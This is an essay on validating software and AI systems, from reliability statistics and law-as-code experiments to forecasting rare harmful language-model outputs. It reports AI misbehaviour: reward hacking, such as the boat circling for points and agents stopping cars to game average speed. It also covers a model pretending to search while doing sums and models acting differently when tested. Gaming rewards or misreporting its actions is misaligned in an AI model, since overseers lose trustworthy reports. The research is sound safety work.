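A benefit program may decide thousands of claims a day, but its reliability target is usually much less strict. At a tenth of a second each, three million tests take three and a half days. The greater obstacle, which Butler and Finelli mention in passing, is that somebody also has to determine whether each answer is correct. If a caseworker needs ten minutes per claim, checking three million answers takes 500,000 hours.

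### What past success predicts

Littlewood and Strigini also ask what a clean record predicts about the future. They use Bayesian statistics, in which a probability expresses how strongly someone believes something, and evidence turns a prior belief into a posterior one. Suppose that a program fails at a constant but unknown rate λ, and that an observer starts by giving every value of λ the same weight. At rate λ, the chance of running t₀ hours without failure is e^(−λt₀). After seeing t₀ clean hours, the observer's belief about λ therefore has the density t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours over this density gives

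P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the probability of running without failure is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one, and a one-in-ten chance of running for another 9,000. Under this prior, an observer must see a program run for a billion hours without failure before giving it an even chance of running for another billion.

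Littlewood and Strigini admit that the prior is unrealistic, since engineers usually know something about how a program was developed. They therefore ask what an observer must already believe if 1,000 hours of failure-free testing are to justify 50% confidence that the program will run for a million hours without failing. In the most favourable case they work out, the observer must have been 46% confident before the test, so the test adds only four percentage points.

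### Where the prior confidence could come from

The engineers may have good reasons to start out confident. They may have proved parts of the program correct, kept the design simple, or built similar products that worked. Littlewood and Strigini agree that all of this is evidence, and try to estimate how strong it is.

If a company's method has succeeded on all n previous projects, and the observer began with no opinion about the method, the chance of success on the next project is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still one in twelve. The formula also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and there is no accepted way to measure how similar two programs are. Littlewood and Strigini ask, for example, whether building an automatic landing system is similar to building a system that transmits the pilot's commands electronically.

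Simple designs are easier to analyse. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that engineers should plan for analysis from the start and keep the number of interacting components low. An agency can also avoid depending on any single program to be extremely reliable. Under British nuclear guidelines in 1993, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail on fewer than one demand in 10,000, so a plant also needed separate protection.

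Proof gives a different kind of support. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), a review of the debate, describes it as evidence for the "probability of perfection", the chance that a program contains no relevant faults. This evidence can be combined with test results. Suppose a reactor has two shutdown systems, one complex and one simple, and either is sufficient. Tests show that the complex system fails on at most one demand in 10,000. Engineers have proved the simple system correct, but there is still one chance in 100 that it has any fault. Both can fail together only if the complex system fails and the simple one is faulty, so the chance of that on a given demand is at most one in a million. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* presents this kind of reasoning as arithmetic that any engineer can do.

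The "one in 100" is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. The 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues later found in three verified systems are a start, but they don't give us a probability for a new program.

Aviation regulators instead use a software standard that requires careful development but not a failure probability. Littlewood and Strigini bluntly paraphrased the reasoning as being that, since nobody can prove the required reliability, "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted". By 2011, faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, so the doubt shifted to whether the test equipment and the test oracle could be trusted. Littlewood and Strigini also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands.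 How much anyone can show depends on the system and the evidence available.

### Outcomes that nobody has seen yet

The rule of three uses only the fact that every test passed. A tester can learn more by also recording what kind of thing happened in each test. Suppose the agency notes which path each of 1,000 claims takes through the program, and 12 of the paths occur exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next claim will take a new path is 12/1,000, or 1.2%. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) traces the method to I. J. Good and Alan Turing's work on the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War.

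Of the 1,000 claims, only 12 took a path that no other claim took. Each of those 12 paths would have been new to someone who had seen the other 999 claims. If the next claim comes from the same source, its chance of taking a new path should be about 12 in 1,000. The tester can estimate this without knowing how many paths exist or how common each one is.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought the method from ecology into software testing. A biologist who catches insects in a rainforest wants to know how many species the traps have missed. In Böhme's analogy, a test input is an insect, and the program's response to it is the species. An error would be a new species, so if no test has produced an error, the Good-Turing figure is an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next test will. Böhme tried the approach on six security-critical programs, with 8.2 months of fuzz testing in total. The estimates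 were reasonably accurate and improved as the number of tests grew.

Ecologists' formulas also help testers decide whether more testing is worthwhile. Suppose that, besides the 12 paths that occurred once, six occurred twice. A standard estimate of the number of paths still missing is 12² / (2 × 6) = 12. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) gives another formula, by which a second batch of 1,000 claims would lower the chance of meeting a new path from 1.2% to about 0.4%.

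The computer scientist John Rushby argued in 1992 that such extrapolation has no basis in software. An engineer can test a bridge at a few critical points because its behaviour changes smoothly between them, whereas a program may treat two nearly identical inputs completely differently. Böhme replies that the estimate doesn't assume smoothness. This is correct, but the estimate is a probability for the inputs the tester generates. A path that random inputs reach once in a billion attempts hardly affects the estimate, but an attacker may take that path on purpose.

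Two objections are harder to answer. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) points out that it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same fault, and in those cases nobody can count the distinct faults. It adds that the tests aren't independent. Many fuzzers create new inputs by altering earlier ones that reached something interesting. According to *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025), later research found that existing methods significantly underestimated the remaining risk for such fuzzers. Böhme had noticed the bias but found that the estimates still improved with more tests.

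A learned system may still handle a situation badly when its data contain only one example of it. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore extends the estimate to situations that appear in the data fewer than a chosen number of times.

### Forecasting rare answers from language models

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can produce a refusal 9,999 times and a dangerous answer once. Testing each request once will probably miss the dangerous answer. If 100,000 users each send a request that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will get one.

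In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this randomness to estimate each request's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. A thousand refusals look the same in a pass-or-fail record, but some of the requests may have been much more likely than others to produce that behaviour.

The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. They assume that the highest scores follow a Gumbel tail, in which the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls in a straight line as the score increases. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it. With 1,000 test requests, the data end at about the one-in-1,000 request, and the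 extended line gives a forecast for the one-in-90,000 request.

In the main experiment, a model wrote 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their base versions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast 90,000. But the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

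Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output in up to 500,000 requests. To save computing time, most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, although a model could word the same information in many other ways. A smaller experiment sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword. Its forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether any request would produce the keyword in more than half of its answers. The largest deployments studied were at most about a thousand times the size of the test sets, while popular models answer billions of requests a day. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend that far, but they haven't shown that it does.

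In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives rare harmful answers. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, sample from that version, and correct for the change. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of an answer. This method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

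Angell and colleagues also show that single answers are misleading. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave one answer to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the requests succeeded. After 10,000 answers to each, 74% had succeeded at least once. Harmless-looking changes in wording could raise a request's probability of success from about one in ten million to more than one in four. Their method needs access to the model's internals, which outsiders usually lack. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates a different risk, extreme use of computing resources, without such access.

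These experiments use requests that researchers wrote or selected. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses conversations that OpenAI's users had with an earlier model. The new model receives each conversation up to one of the earlier model's replies and writes its own reply. The share of bad replies is the forecast of the rate after release. Across about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. When a behaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time.

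For GPT-5.4, the newest of the four, assuming that nothing would change did about as well overall as the forecast, because many of the rates hardly moved. The forecast was worst for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while pretending to search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the live system. They acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million, as the rule of three implies.

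### Real use, a fixed system and a recognisable error

All these methods assume that the tests resemble real use, that the system doesn't change, and that the tester can recognise a wrong answer.

Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to convert results from one site to the other. Use also changes over time. Williams and colleagues found that the rates of many misbehaviours varied more during one model's life than from one model to the next, though OpenAI's own adjustments may explain part of this. Attackers adapt to the defences they meet, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Even a realistic test set may contain less information than its size suggests. If a programmer generates 3,000 claims from 30 templates by changing only names and amounts, the agency may have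 little more than 30 independent tests.

Any change to the program weakens the earlier record, because a repair can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini say the only way to regain confidence is to run the altered program for a long time without failure. Strictly speaking, a benefit agency that updates its rules every April would have to restart its count of failure-free running each time. The maintainers will argue that the update left most of the program unchanged. That may be true, but the argument rests on their understanding of the code.

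The assumption that testers will recognise errors is the one most likely to fail when the specification itself is wrong. Böhme stresses that statistical guarantees cover only the kinds of error that the testing tool can detect. Similarly, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads that a drug had "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If a checker notices only one wrong decision in ten, the bound on the error rate after 3,000 clean tests rises from 0.1% to 1%. Testers can find some errors without knowing the right answers, for example by comparing separately written programs. But if the expected answers come from the official's guidance, even three million clean tests put no limit on how many hospital patients wrongly lose their payments.

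## Experiments in which people turn laws into code

If two programmers encode the same sentence of a statute and their programs treat the same claimant differently, the difference needs investigating before either program goes live. One programmer may have made a mistake, or the sentence may allow both readings, in which case someone with authority has to choose between them. Researchers have deliberately produced such differences by giving several people the same legal text to encode. The texts have included a speed limit, parts of a copyright act and a provision on bankruptcy.

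### One commute and 52 programs

A speed limit seems easy to automate because the speed and the limit are both numbers, and a prosecutor does not have to prove that the driver meant to speed. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested this impression in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, which they presented at a robotics and law conference at Stanford in 2013. They took an hour of speed readings from the on-board computer of a Toyota Prius on its owner's commute, and compiled a second file with the speed limits along the route. They gave programmers two weeks to write programs that would find the violations and issue mock tickets. The programmers were third-year computer science students at the West Point military academy, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013).

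Fifty-two programmers separately wrote programs to issue speeding tickets. One group had to implement the letter of the law, another its intent, and a third a detailed written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked. All the programs processed the same drive, but the Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?* reports that the number of tickets ranged from zero to a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit.

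A hypothetical case shows how the ticket counts can differ so much even if nobody makes an arithmetic error. Suppose the sensor takes a reading every second, and a driver spends ten minutes at five miles an hour over the limit. If the program counts each reading as an offence, the driver gets 600 tickets. If it counts consecutive readings over the limit as a single offence, the driver gets one. If it tolerates ten miles an hour over the limit, the driver gets none. Joining consecutive readings also creates a problem, because a driver who drifts above and below the limit 20 times in those ten minutes gets 20 tickets, while one who stays above it throughout gets one.

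No one had needed to settle such questions in law, because a police officer with a speed gun sees a small fraction of all speeding and usually overlooks the first five or ten miles an hour over the limit. In Jackson and Zave's formula, the facts about the world (W) included the assumption that police would rarely measure a car's speed, which is false once a sensor measures it continuously. If a program issues one ticket for each reading over the limit, a sensor that reads twice as often would double the fines for the same driving under the same law. The Prius also exceeded the limit on hills when its cruise control was set exactly at the limit, so a literal program could punish a driver who was trying to comply.

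Some of the students who had implemented the letter of the law noticed that their programs issued far more tickets than any officer would. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that when the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, all but one said no. The exception would have agreed if she could build in a secret exemption for herself. These programmers could recognise a bad result without the researchers giving them a correct answer to compare it with, because they knew from ordinary life roughly how many tickets an hour's commute should produce.

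The range of results needs careful interpretation because it describes the most extreme of 52 programs, and part of the spread came from deliberately giving the groups different instructions. The students also had no traffic department to consult. But even a traffic department would have to decide what counts as one offence, and the experiment is good evidence that programmers will make that decision themselves if nobody else does.

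Shay and her colleagues recommended that the legislature or the police draft a software specification and test the programs rigorously. This should make the programs' results more consistent, but whoever writes the specification then decides how much speeding to tolerate. According to Robohub, the researchers therefore warned against leaving the coding to outside contractors, because details that seem minor can require a decision by someone with the authority to make rules. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, add that all decisions about context must be made in advance for an algorithm, whereas an officer can make them at the roadside. For example, many red-light cameras are set to ignore cars that enter within the first 0.1 or 0.2 seconds of the red light.

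Hartzog and colleagues propose that an agency that automates one stage of enforcement should deliberately keep human judgement, and some inefficiency, at another. They concede that automation can make enforcement more consistent and reduce the abuse of discretion. Their proposal would let a person cancel the 599 surplus tickets, but a driver's outcome would then depend on who reviews the case.

### What changes when coders agree on their terms

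Unlike the West Point students, the three research assistants in *Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2023) had legal training. They had already encoded legislation together in a larger project, part of the rules as code movement, whose supporters want legislation in a form that a computer can run. Over two weeks in late 2020, they encoded parts of the Australian Copyright Act, with up to seven and a half hours for the work each week.

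They wrote in Defeasible Deontic Logic. Each rule has the form "if these conditions hold, then this follows", and what follows may be an obligation, a permission, a prohibition or an exemption. "Defeasible" means that one rule can override another. In the benefit example, "if a claimant is in hospital, the payment continues" could override "if a claimant has been absent for more than 28 days, the payment stops". The smallest parts of a rule, called atoms, each stand for a legal term or statement. The coder has to choose the atoms, so one coder might write "absentFromHome" where another writes "notAtAddress", and the computer will treat these as unrelated even if both coders meant the same thing.

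In the first week, the participants encoded four exceptions to copyright infringement, for research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, and news reporting. They could not communicate with each other, and their encoded rules were on average 4.27% similar. In the second week, they first drafted a shared list of atoms at a compulsory two-hour online meeting. They then worked alone again, this time on the sections that define what copyright protects and what infringes it. The average similarity rose to 57.64%.

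Coders who understand a section in the same way can still divide it into different atoms and give them different names, so the first figure does not mean that three people with legal training disagreed about 96% of the law. The meeting removed much of the scope for such differences, but the experiment cannot show that it caused the whole increase. The participants encoded different sections each week, so the second set may have been easier to encode alike, and they had also had a week's practice. There were only three pairs of coders to compare, and no other group did the second week's work without a meeting. The meeting probably still had a large effect, because a shared vocabulary removes the kind of difference that coders working separately are bound to produce.

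After the meeting, the participants still made different choices about what the Act meant. Witt and colleagues list several sources of difficulty, which the benefit rule can illustrate:

| Difficulty | How it could arise in a benefit statute |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | The claimant must return "within a reasonable time" |
| Ambiguous syntax | In "a relative or carer living with the claimant", the relative may or may not have to live there |
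| Inclusive lists | "Absence includes travel abroad" leaves open what else it includes |
| Overlap with other provisions | Another section, or another statute, defines "home" differently |
| Uncertain facts | Nobody can say in advance whether a particular claimant's five weeks at a sister's house was a move |

A lawyer can often resolve the first four by consulting definitions, court decisions and the purpose of the statute. This brings the code closer to the meaning that the courts have approved, which Witt and colleagues call "legal alignment". Their term "technical validation" covers only checking that the code follows the rules and conventions of the coding language, so it is much narrower than "validation" in systems engineering. A rule can pass this technical check and still misstate the Act. The researchers consulted case law when they assessed the files, but they had told participants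 to encode only the sections themselves, so the experiment didn't measure how far lawyers would still differ after consulting the precedents.

Similarity also doesn't guarantee accuracy. If the coders accept a mistaken definition at the meeting, their files will become more alike and all three will be wrong. The meeting may also hide places where the statute is unclear. Suppose one coder counts a hospital stay as absence and another doesn't. If they work separately, they can find the disagreement by comparing files and ask the drafters what was meant. If they settle the point before they start, the files will match and the drafters may never hear of it. An agency that wants consistent code should therefore agree on terms early, but one that wants to find unclear passages would do better to have the coders work separately and compare results before agreeing on terms.

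### Fifteen tools for bankrupt debtors

The literature on legal software commonly advises developers to automate only clear rules, leaving vague standards to people, and to put a lawyer on the team. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) tested both recommendations in *Code-ifying the Law* by having 15 teams turn a provision of the US Bankruptcy Code into a web tool for the public. Five teams had one computer scientist, four had two, and six had a computer scientist and a law student.

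Bankruptcy cancels many debts to give people a fresh start, but some debts survive it. The provision's list of these includes debts for fraud, embezzlement or theft, as well as child support and alimony. Student loans also survive unless repaying them would impose "undue hardship" on the debtor and the debtor's dependents. The teams received the text of the provision and instructions to represent it faithfully. Their tools had to ask users about their situation and predict whether the provision applied to them.

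Escher and colleagues recorded the teams' screens and conversations, and saved a copy of the code every 30 seconds. They then tested each finished tool on hypothetical debtors with several kinds of debt. Most of the tools gave incorrect legal advice, and they tended to make the law harsher than it is. This was also true of tools from teams with a law student. The participants didn't recognise the errors.

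Several teams mistranslated the relation between the three kinds of debt. Courts all agree that each debt must be considered separately. Suppose a debtor owes $20,000 that she embezzled from an employer, and also has a student loan that she could not repay without undue hardship. Bankruptcy can cancel the loan, but she must still repay the embezzled money. These teams believed that someone who had committed fraud could escape the resulting debt by taking out a student loan. In one recorded conversation, a computer scientist asked a teammate whether the provision really meant this. The teammate replied that it didn't seem right, but "that seems like what it's saying".

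The provision is one long sentence, which helps explain this misreading. It opens with the rule that bankruptcy does not release a debtor "from any debt", then lists the kinds of debt this covers in numbered paragraphs. The word "unless" starts the paragraph on student loans and applies only to them. A debt therefore survives if it is for fraud, if it is for family support, or if it is a student loan and repaying it would not cause undue hardship. A reader who applies "unless" to the whole list will conclude that hardship from repaying a student loan also cancels a debt for fraud.

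A related mistake is to give one answer for each debtor when the law requires one for each debt. A tool that does this will be wrong about either the embezzler's loan or the stolen money. The instructions may have encouraged this mistake, since they called for a prediction about whether the provision applied to the user's "case". But part of the task was to recognise that the answer could differ from debt to debt.

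This error matters because it is in the part of the provision that no court disputes. If clear rules were safe to automate, the teams should have got this part right and had trouble only with "undue hardship". Legal scholars call a rule clear when lawyers agree on how to apply it, but that agreement depends on training. The computer scientists didn't have that training, and they did not get the rule from the text alone.

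The phrase "undue hardship" was also difficult to code because courts apply different tests for it. Most federal appeals courts use the strict *Brunner* test, which requires debtors to prove that they could not maintain a minimal standard of living if they had to repay, that this is likely to continue for much of the repayment period, and that they have made good-faith efforts to repay. Courts in the First and Eighth Circuits consider the debtor's circumstances as a whole, which is more lenient. An accurate tool would therefore need to account for where the case will be heard. Computer scientists who found these tests online left them out because they thought they had to keep to the words of the statute. One looked up "dependents", found the definition in tax law and looked no further, although bankruptcy law defines the word differently.

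The computer scientists spent a median of seven minutes on legal research, compared with 31 for the law students. One computer scientist thought the task "very simple", while a law student called it "tricky". Mixed teams still made errors, which Escher and colleagues attribute to failures of communication between people who reasoned differently. The computer scientists took the meaning of the law from its words, while the law students thought about how courts apply it but treated the software as a black box. By design, the law students had taken no college courses in computer science and the computer scientists had taken no graduate courses in law, so neither partner could check the other's part of the translation.

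They could still have tested the result together. A law student who entered a debtor with both an embezzlement debt and a student loan would have had a good chance of seeing that the answer was wrong, without reading any code. Escher and colleagues found the errors with such tests. A tester could therefore see the gap before anyone could rely on the tools, but only by thinking to combine two debts and knowing what the answer should be. The speed-limit programmers could judge their results from their experience of driving, but few computer scientists have comparable experience of bankruptcy.

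Fifteen teams are enough to show that such errors happen easily, but comparing six mixed teams with nine others can't show how much a lawyer helps. All six law students attended the same university, and none had practised as a qualified lawyer. Escher and colleagues compare their setting to non-profit projects and to legal hackathons, where small teams build tools in a few hours. They warn against applying the results to companies such as the maker of TurboTax, which have refined their products for decades. The five-hour limit itself probably did little harm, because every team finished within four and a half hours and the average was about three, including a warm-up exercise. But the format left out everything that normally follows a first version, such as review by a senior lawyer or a call from a user who got an absurd answer.

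### When separate programs agree

Comparing separately written programs can reveal disagreements. In the 1980s, some engineers hoped it could also show that the programs' answers were correct. They proposed running two versions of a safety-critical program on many inputs and accepting every answer on which the two agreed, so that nobody would have to work out the right answers by hand. This works only if separate programmers rarely make mistakes that affect the same inputs.

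Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for an anti-missile system, which had to evaluate 15 conditions on a set of radar points and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

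Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. If they had failed independently, at least two would have failed together on about 127 tests, according to the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), but this happened on 1,255. Three or more would be expected to fail together less than once in a million tests, but this happened 704 times. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

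One of the shared mistakes was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one point between the lines to the other two. The points are in line if the angle is 180 degrees, with the first point between the other two, or zero, with both of the others on the same side of it. More than one programmer forgot one of these cases. As a result, one program failed 231 tests and another failed 37, all of which the first program also failed.

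About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found occurred in two or more programs. The shared faults they examined all involved programs from both universities, so recruiting programmers from different places had not prevented them. Supporters of multi-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it.

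Two programs that fail the same test may still give different wrong answers. Each program produced 241 results per test, so two programs could be wrong about different results, and comparing them would expose the errors. But when a question has only two possible answers, such as whether a payment stops or whether a debt survives bankruptcy, two wrong programs always agree. Any disagreement between two encodings of a statute therefore deserves an explanation, but agreement is much weaker evidence that both are right, especially on difficult cases, where coders are most likely to make the same mistake.

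Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for the shared faults. An earlier experiment had exposed its ambiguities, and they had rewritten it before the students began. Few statutes are tested and revised this way before someone has to encode them. An unclear text would probably lead to more shared mistakes. Shape of Code notes that people often raise this possibility, but its author knows of no published study that has tested it.

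### Would professionals with more time do better?

All four experiments used students or research assistants, and they differed greatly in the time allowed.

| Text | Who wrote the code | Time | What the researchers compared it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 52 computer science students | Two weeks | The other programs |
| Copyright Act | 3 legally trained research assistants | Up to 7.5 hours in each of two weeks | The other files, then the meaning approved by courts |
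| Bankruptcy Code | 19 computer scientists and 6 law students | Up to 5 hours | Hypothetical debtors and settled law |
| Anti-missile specification | 27 computer science students | About 48 hours each, on average | A reference program |

Experience probably reduces the number of errors. Shape of Code points out that later, similar studies had much lower error rates than Knight and Leveson's, and suggests that Knight and Leveson's rates were higher because they used students. It is less clear that experience makes the remaining errors independent. The most experienced real-time programmer among the 27, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program with several faults that also appeared in other programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may remove the careless mistakes peculiar to one person and leave the misconceptions that many people share. If so, a team of professionals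 would make fewer errors than the students but share a larger proportion of them.

The bankruptcy teams stopped early because they saw nothing wrong, so more time would not have helped them. By contrast, Knight and Leveson's students estimated their programs' reliability at between 75% and 100%, and most of the programs did better than estimated. The students had received 15 sample inputs with the correct outputs, and spent more than half of their time debugging and testing. The worked examples plausibly mattered more than the additional hours, though the tasks are too different for a firm conclusion. Statutes rarely include such examples, but the drafters of the 28-day rule could have supplied 15 imaginary claimants, possibly including one in hospital, with the date on which each claimant's payments should stop.

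We can't estimate from these experiments how often such errors occur in a real agency's software, because the samples are too small and an agency has managers, lawyers and years of complaints to learn from. The experiments are better evidence about how the errors arise, because the researchers could watch people make them or compare many attempts at the same text, which an investigator who finds a wrong rule in an old benefit program usually can't do.

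### The same test with AI agents

Forty years later, writing a program many times over costs almost nothing. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct programs. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent, language model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 admission tests and went on to a million more.

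More than half of the programs, 27, never failed. At least two programs failed the same test on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Programs written in different programming languages by agents from different companies sometimes failed exactly the same tests.

The most common mistake was in deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which two of the conditions require. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but the smallest circle that contains them can be much smaller. If the points are almost in a line, the circle through all three is enormous, so the programs reported that the points didn't fit when they did.

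A less common fault shows how hard it can be to tell whether an error came from the specification or the programming. Some of the agents' programs compared an angle with a threshold in a roundabout way, which is correct in exact arithmetic but gives different results when the computer rounds. Ron and colleagues attribute this to an ambiguity in the specification. Four of Knight and Leveson's students had made a very similar mistake by comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, and Knight and Leveson had blamed a poor understanding of numerical analysis. The two research teams thus disagree about whether the same specification is ambiguous. Lawyers and programmers can expect similar disputes about whether the statute or the code is at fault when a benefit program goes wrong.

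Ron and colleagues are nevertheless optimistic about using several versions at once. They formed every possible group of three programs and let each group decide by majority vote. Single programs failed an average of 387 tests, and groups of three failed an average of 131. However, one program failed 10,469 tests. Without it, the average for a single program would be about 173, so most of the benefit came from outvoting that program. The worst groups still failed 419 tests, because a vote can't correct a mistake that two of the three members share.

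The specification was also a favourable case, with precise mathematical conditions and a reference program to supply the right answers. A statute has neither, so an agency that asked three models to encode it would see only where their programs agreed or differed, not which were right. The disagreements may be more useful to the agency than the majority answer. It could generate 48 versions of a benefit rule, run thousands of imaginary claimants through them, and ask a lawyer to review the claimants whom the versions treat differently. This would cost far less than having a lawyer check every case, and the agency could do it before making any real payments. The lawyer should also check a sample of the cases on which all 48 versions agree.

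## Experiments with systems that learn from rewards and data

Training stores a learned system's behaviour in millions or billions of numbers, so the system has no written rule that a programmer could explain to a lawyer, as a coded benefit system does. Developers judge it mainly by its scores, and a good score can hide a gap in three ways. The reward may measure the wrong thing. The reward may be right, but the system may learn a different goal that earned the same reward during training. Or several behaviours may fit the training data equally well, so chance decides which one the system learns. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists some of these as "synonymous or closely related concepts", but each needs a different check.

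### The boat that circled for points

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries out actions and receives a numerical reward for them. Training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) is the original account of the agent trained this way to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people understand the aim as finishing the race quickly, but the game awards points only for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's researchers assumed the score would reflect how well the agent raced, and used the game in an internal benchmark.

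The gap between scoring and racing probably opened in stages. At first the boat steers almost at random, and any change that takes it further along the course also brings it to more targets, so its score and its racing improve together. Then it comes across a lagoon where three targets reappear soon after it hits them. Suppose each target is worth 100 points, and a two-minute race passes 40 of them, for 4,000 points. If a circle in the lagoon takes six seconds and hits all three targets, two minutes of circling earns 6,000. Training then favours circling and improves its timing. OpenAI's agent hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20% more than human players.

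In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues classify the target points as a shaping reward, which is given for steps towards a goal to make learning easier. Shaping can change the best strategy unless it is "potential-based". In the simplest version, the designer gives every position a value, and each move earns the new position's value minus the old one's. The gains and losses on any route back to the starting point then cancel out. If the boat earned a point for every metre towards the finish and lost one for every metre back, circling would earn nothing overall.

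*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* shows that if an agent may choose its actions with any probabilities, some change in strategy will raise the proxy reward while lowering the true one, unless one of the rewards is constant or both rank all strategies identically. Training may never find that change, however. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a strong algorithm may find a loophole that a weaker one misses, so a reward that worked for one agent may fail for its successor.

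Anyone watching only the boat's score would have seen steady success. A count of finished races or a minute of video would have exposed the problem. Both were easy to get, but someone first had to suspect that a boat could score well without racing.

### Better agents, worse results

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied how agents trained on flawed proxy rewards behave as they become more capable. They built nine proxies in simulations of road traffic, pandemic policy, blood-sugar control and an Atari game. Some proxies gave the right aims the wrong weights, some used a different measure of the same idea, and one measured only part of the road network. Pan and colleagues trained agents on each proxy and then scored them on the true reward, which they had also specified. They made agents more capable mainly by making the neural network 100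 to 10,000 times larger.

In one traffic simulation, the goal was short journeys, but agents were rewarded for a proxy, the average speed of all cars. Agents with small networks let their car merge onto the motorway, which slowed the other traffic a little. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the slip road. For example, if merging slowed all 20 cars to 25 metres a second, stopping one car while the other 19 travelled at 30 would raise the average to 28.5, even though the stopped car would never arrive.

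As agents became more capable, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. For four of those five, it fell suddenly at a certain network size while the proxy score kept rising. Pan and colleagues call these sudden changes phase transitions. The remaining four proxies caused no such fall, and in one version of the Atari game the more capable agents generally did better on both measures. The experiment therefore doesn't show that greater capability always widens a gap, even when researchers deliberately choose a flawed proxy.

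The experiment shows why early checks can mislead. An engineer who tested the small networks would have seen acceptable driving, and extending the trend would not have predicted the change. Comparing the proxy with the true reward might not have helped either, because in most cases the two remained positively correlated even in agents that exploited the proxy.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents without using the true reward, by comparing each agent's actions with those of a smaller agent that people had judged acceptable. Guessing would rank a bad agent as more suspicious than a good one 50% of the time. The best detector did so 89% of the time on one task, but every detector fell below 60% on at least one other. Each task involved only 10 to 23 agents, so these figures are rough.

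Training records may contain better clues to reward hacking than the reward curve. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the direction of the changes to a model's internal numbers shifted much more in runs with reward hacking than in clean runs. Keeping the changes close to the directions seen in a clean run delayed the hacking. A developer could record these directions, but would need a run known to be clean for comparison.

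### The right reward and the wrong goal

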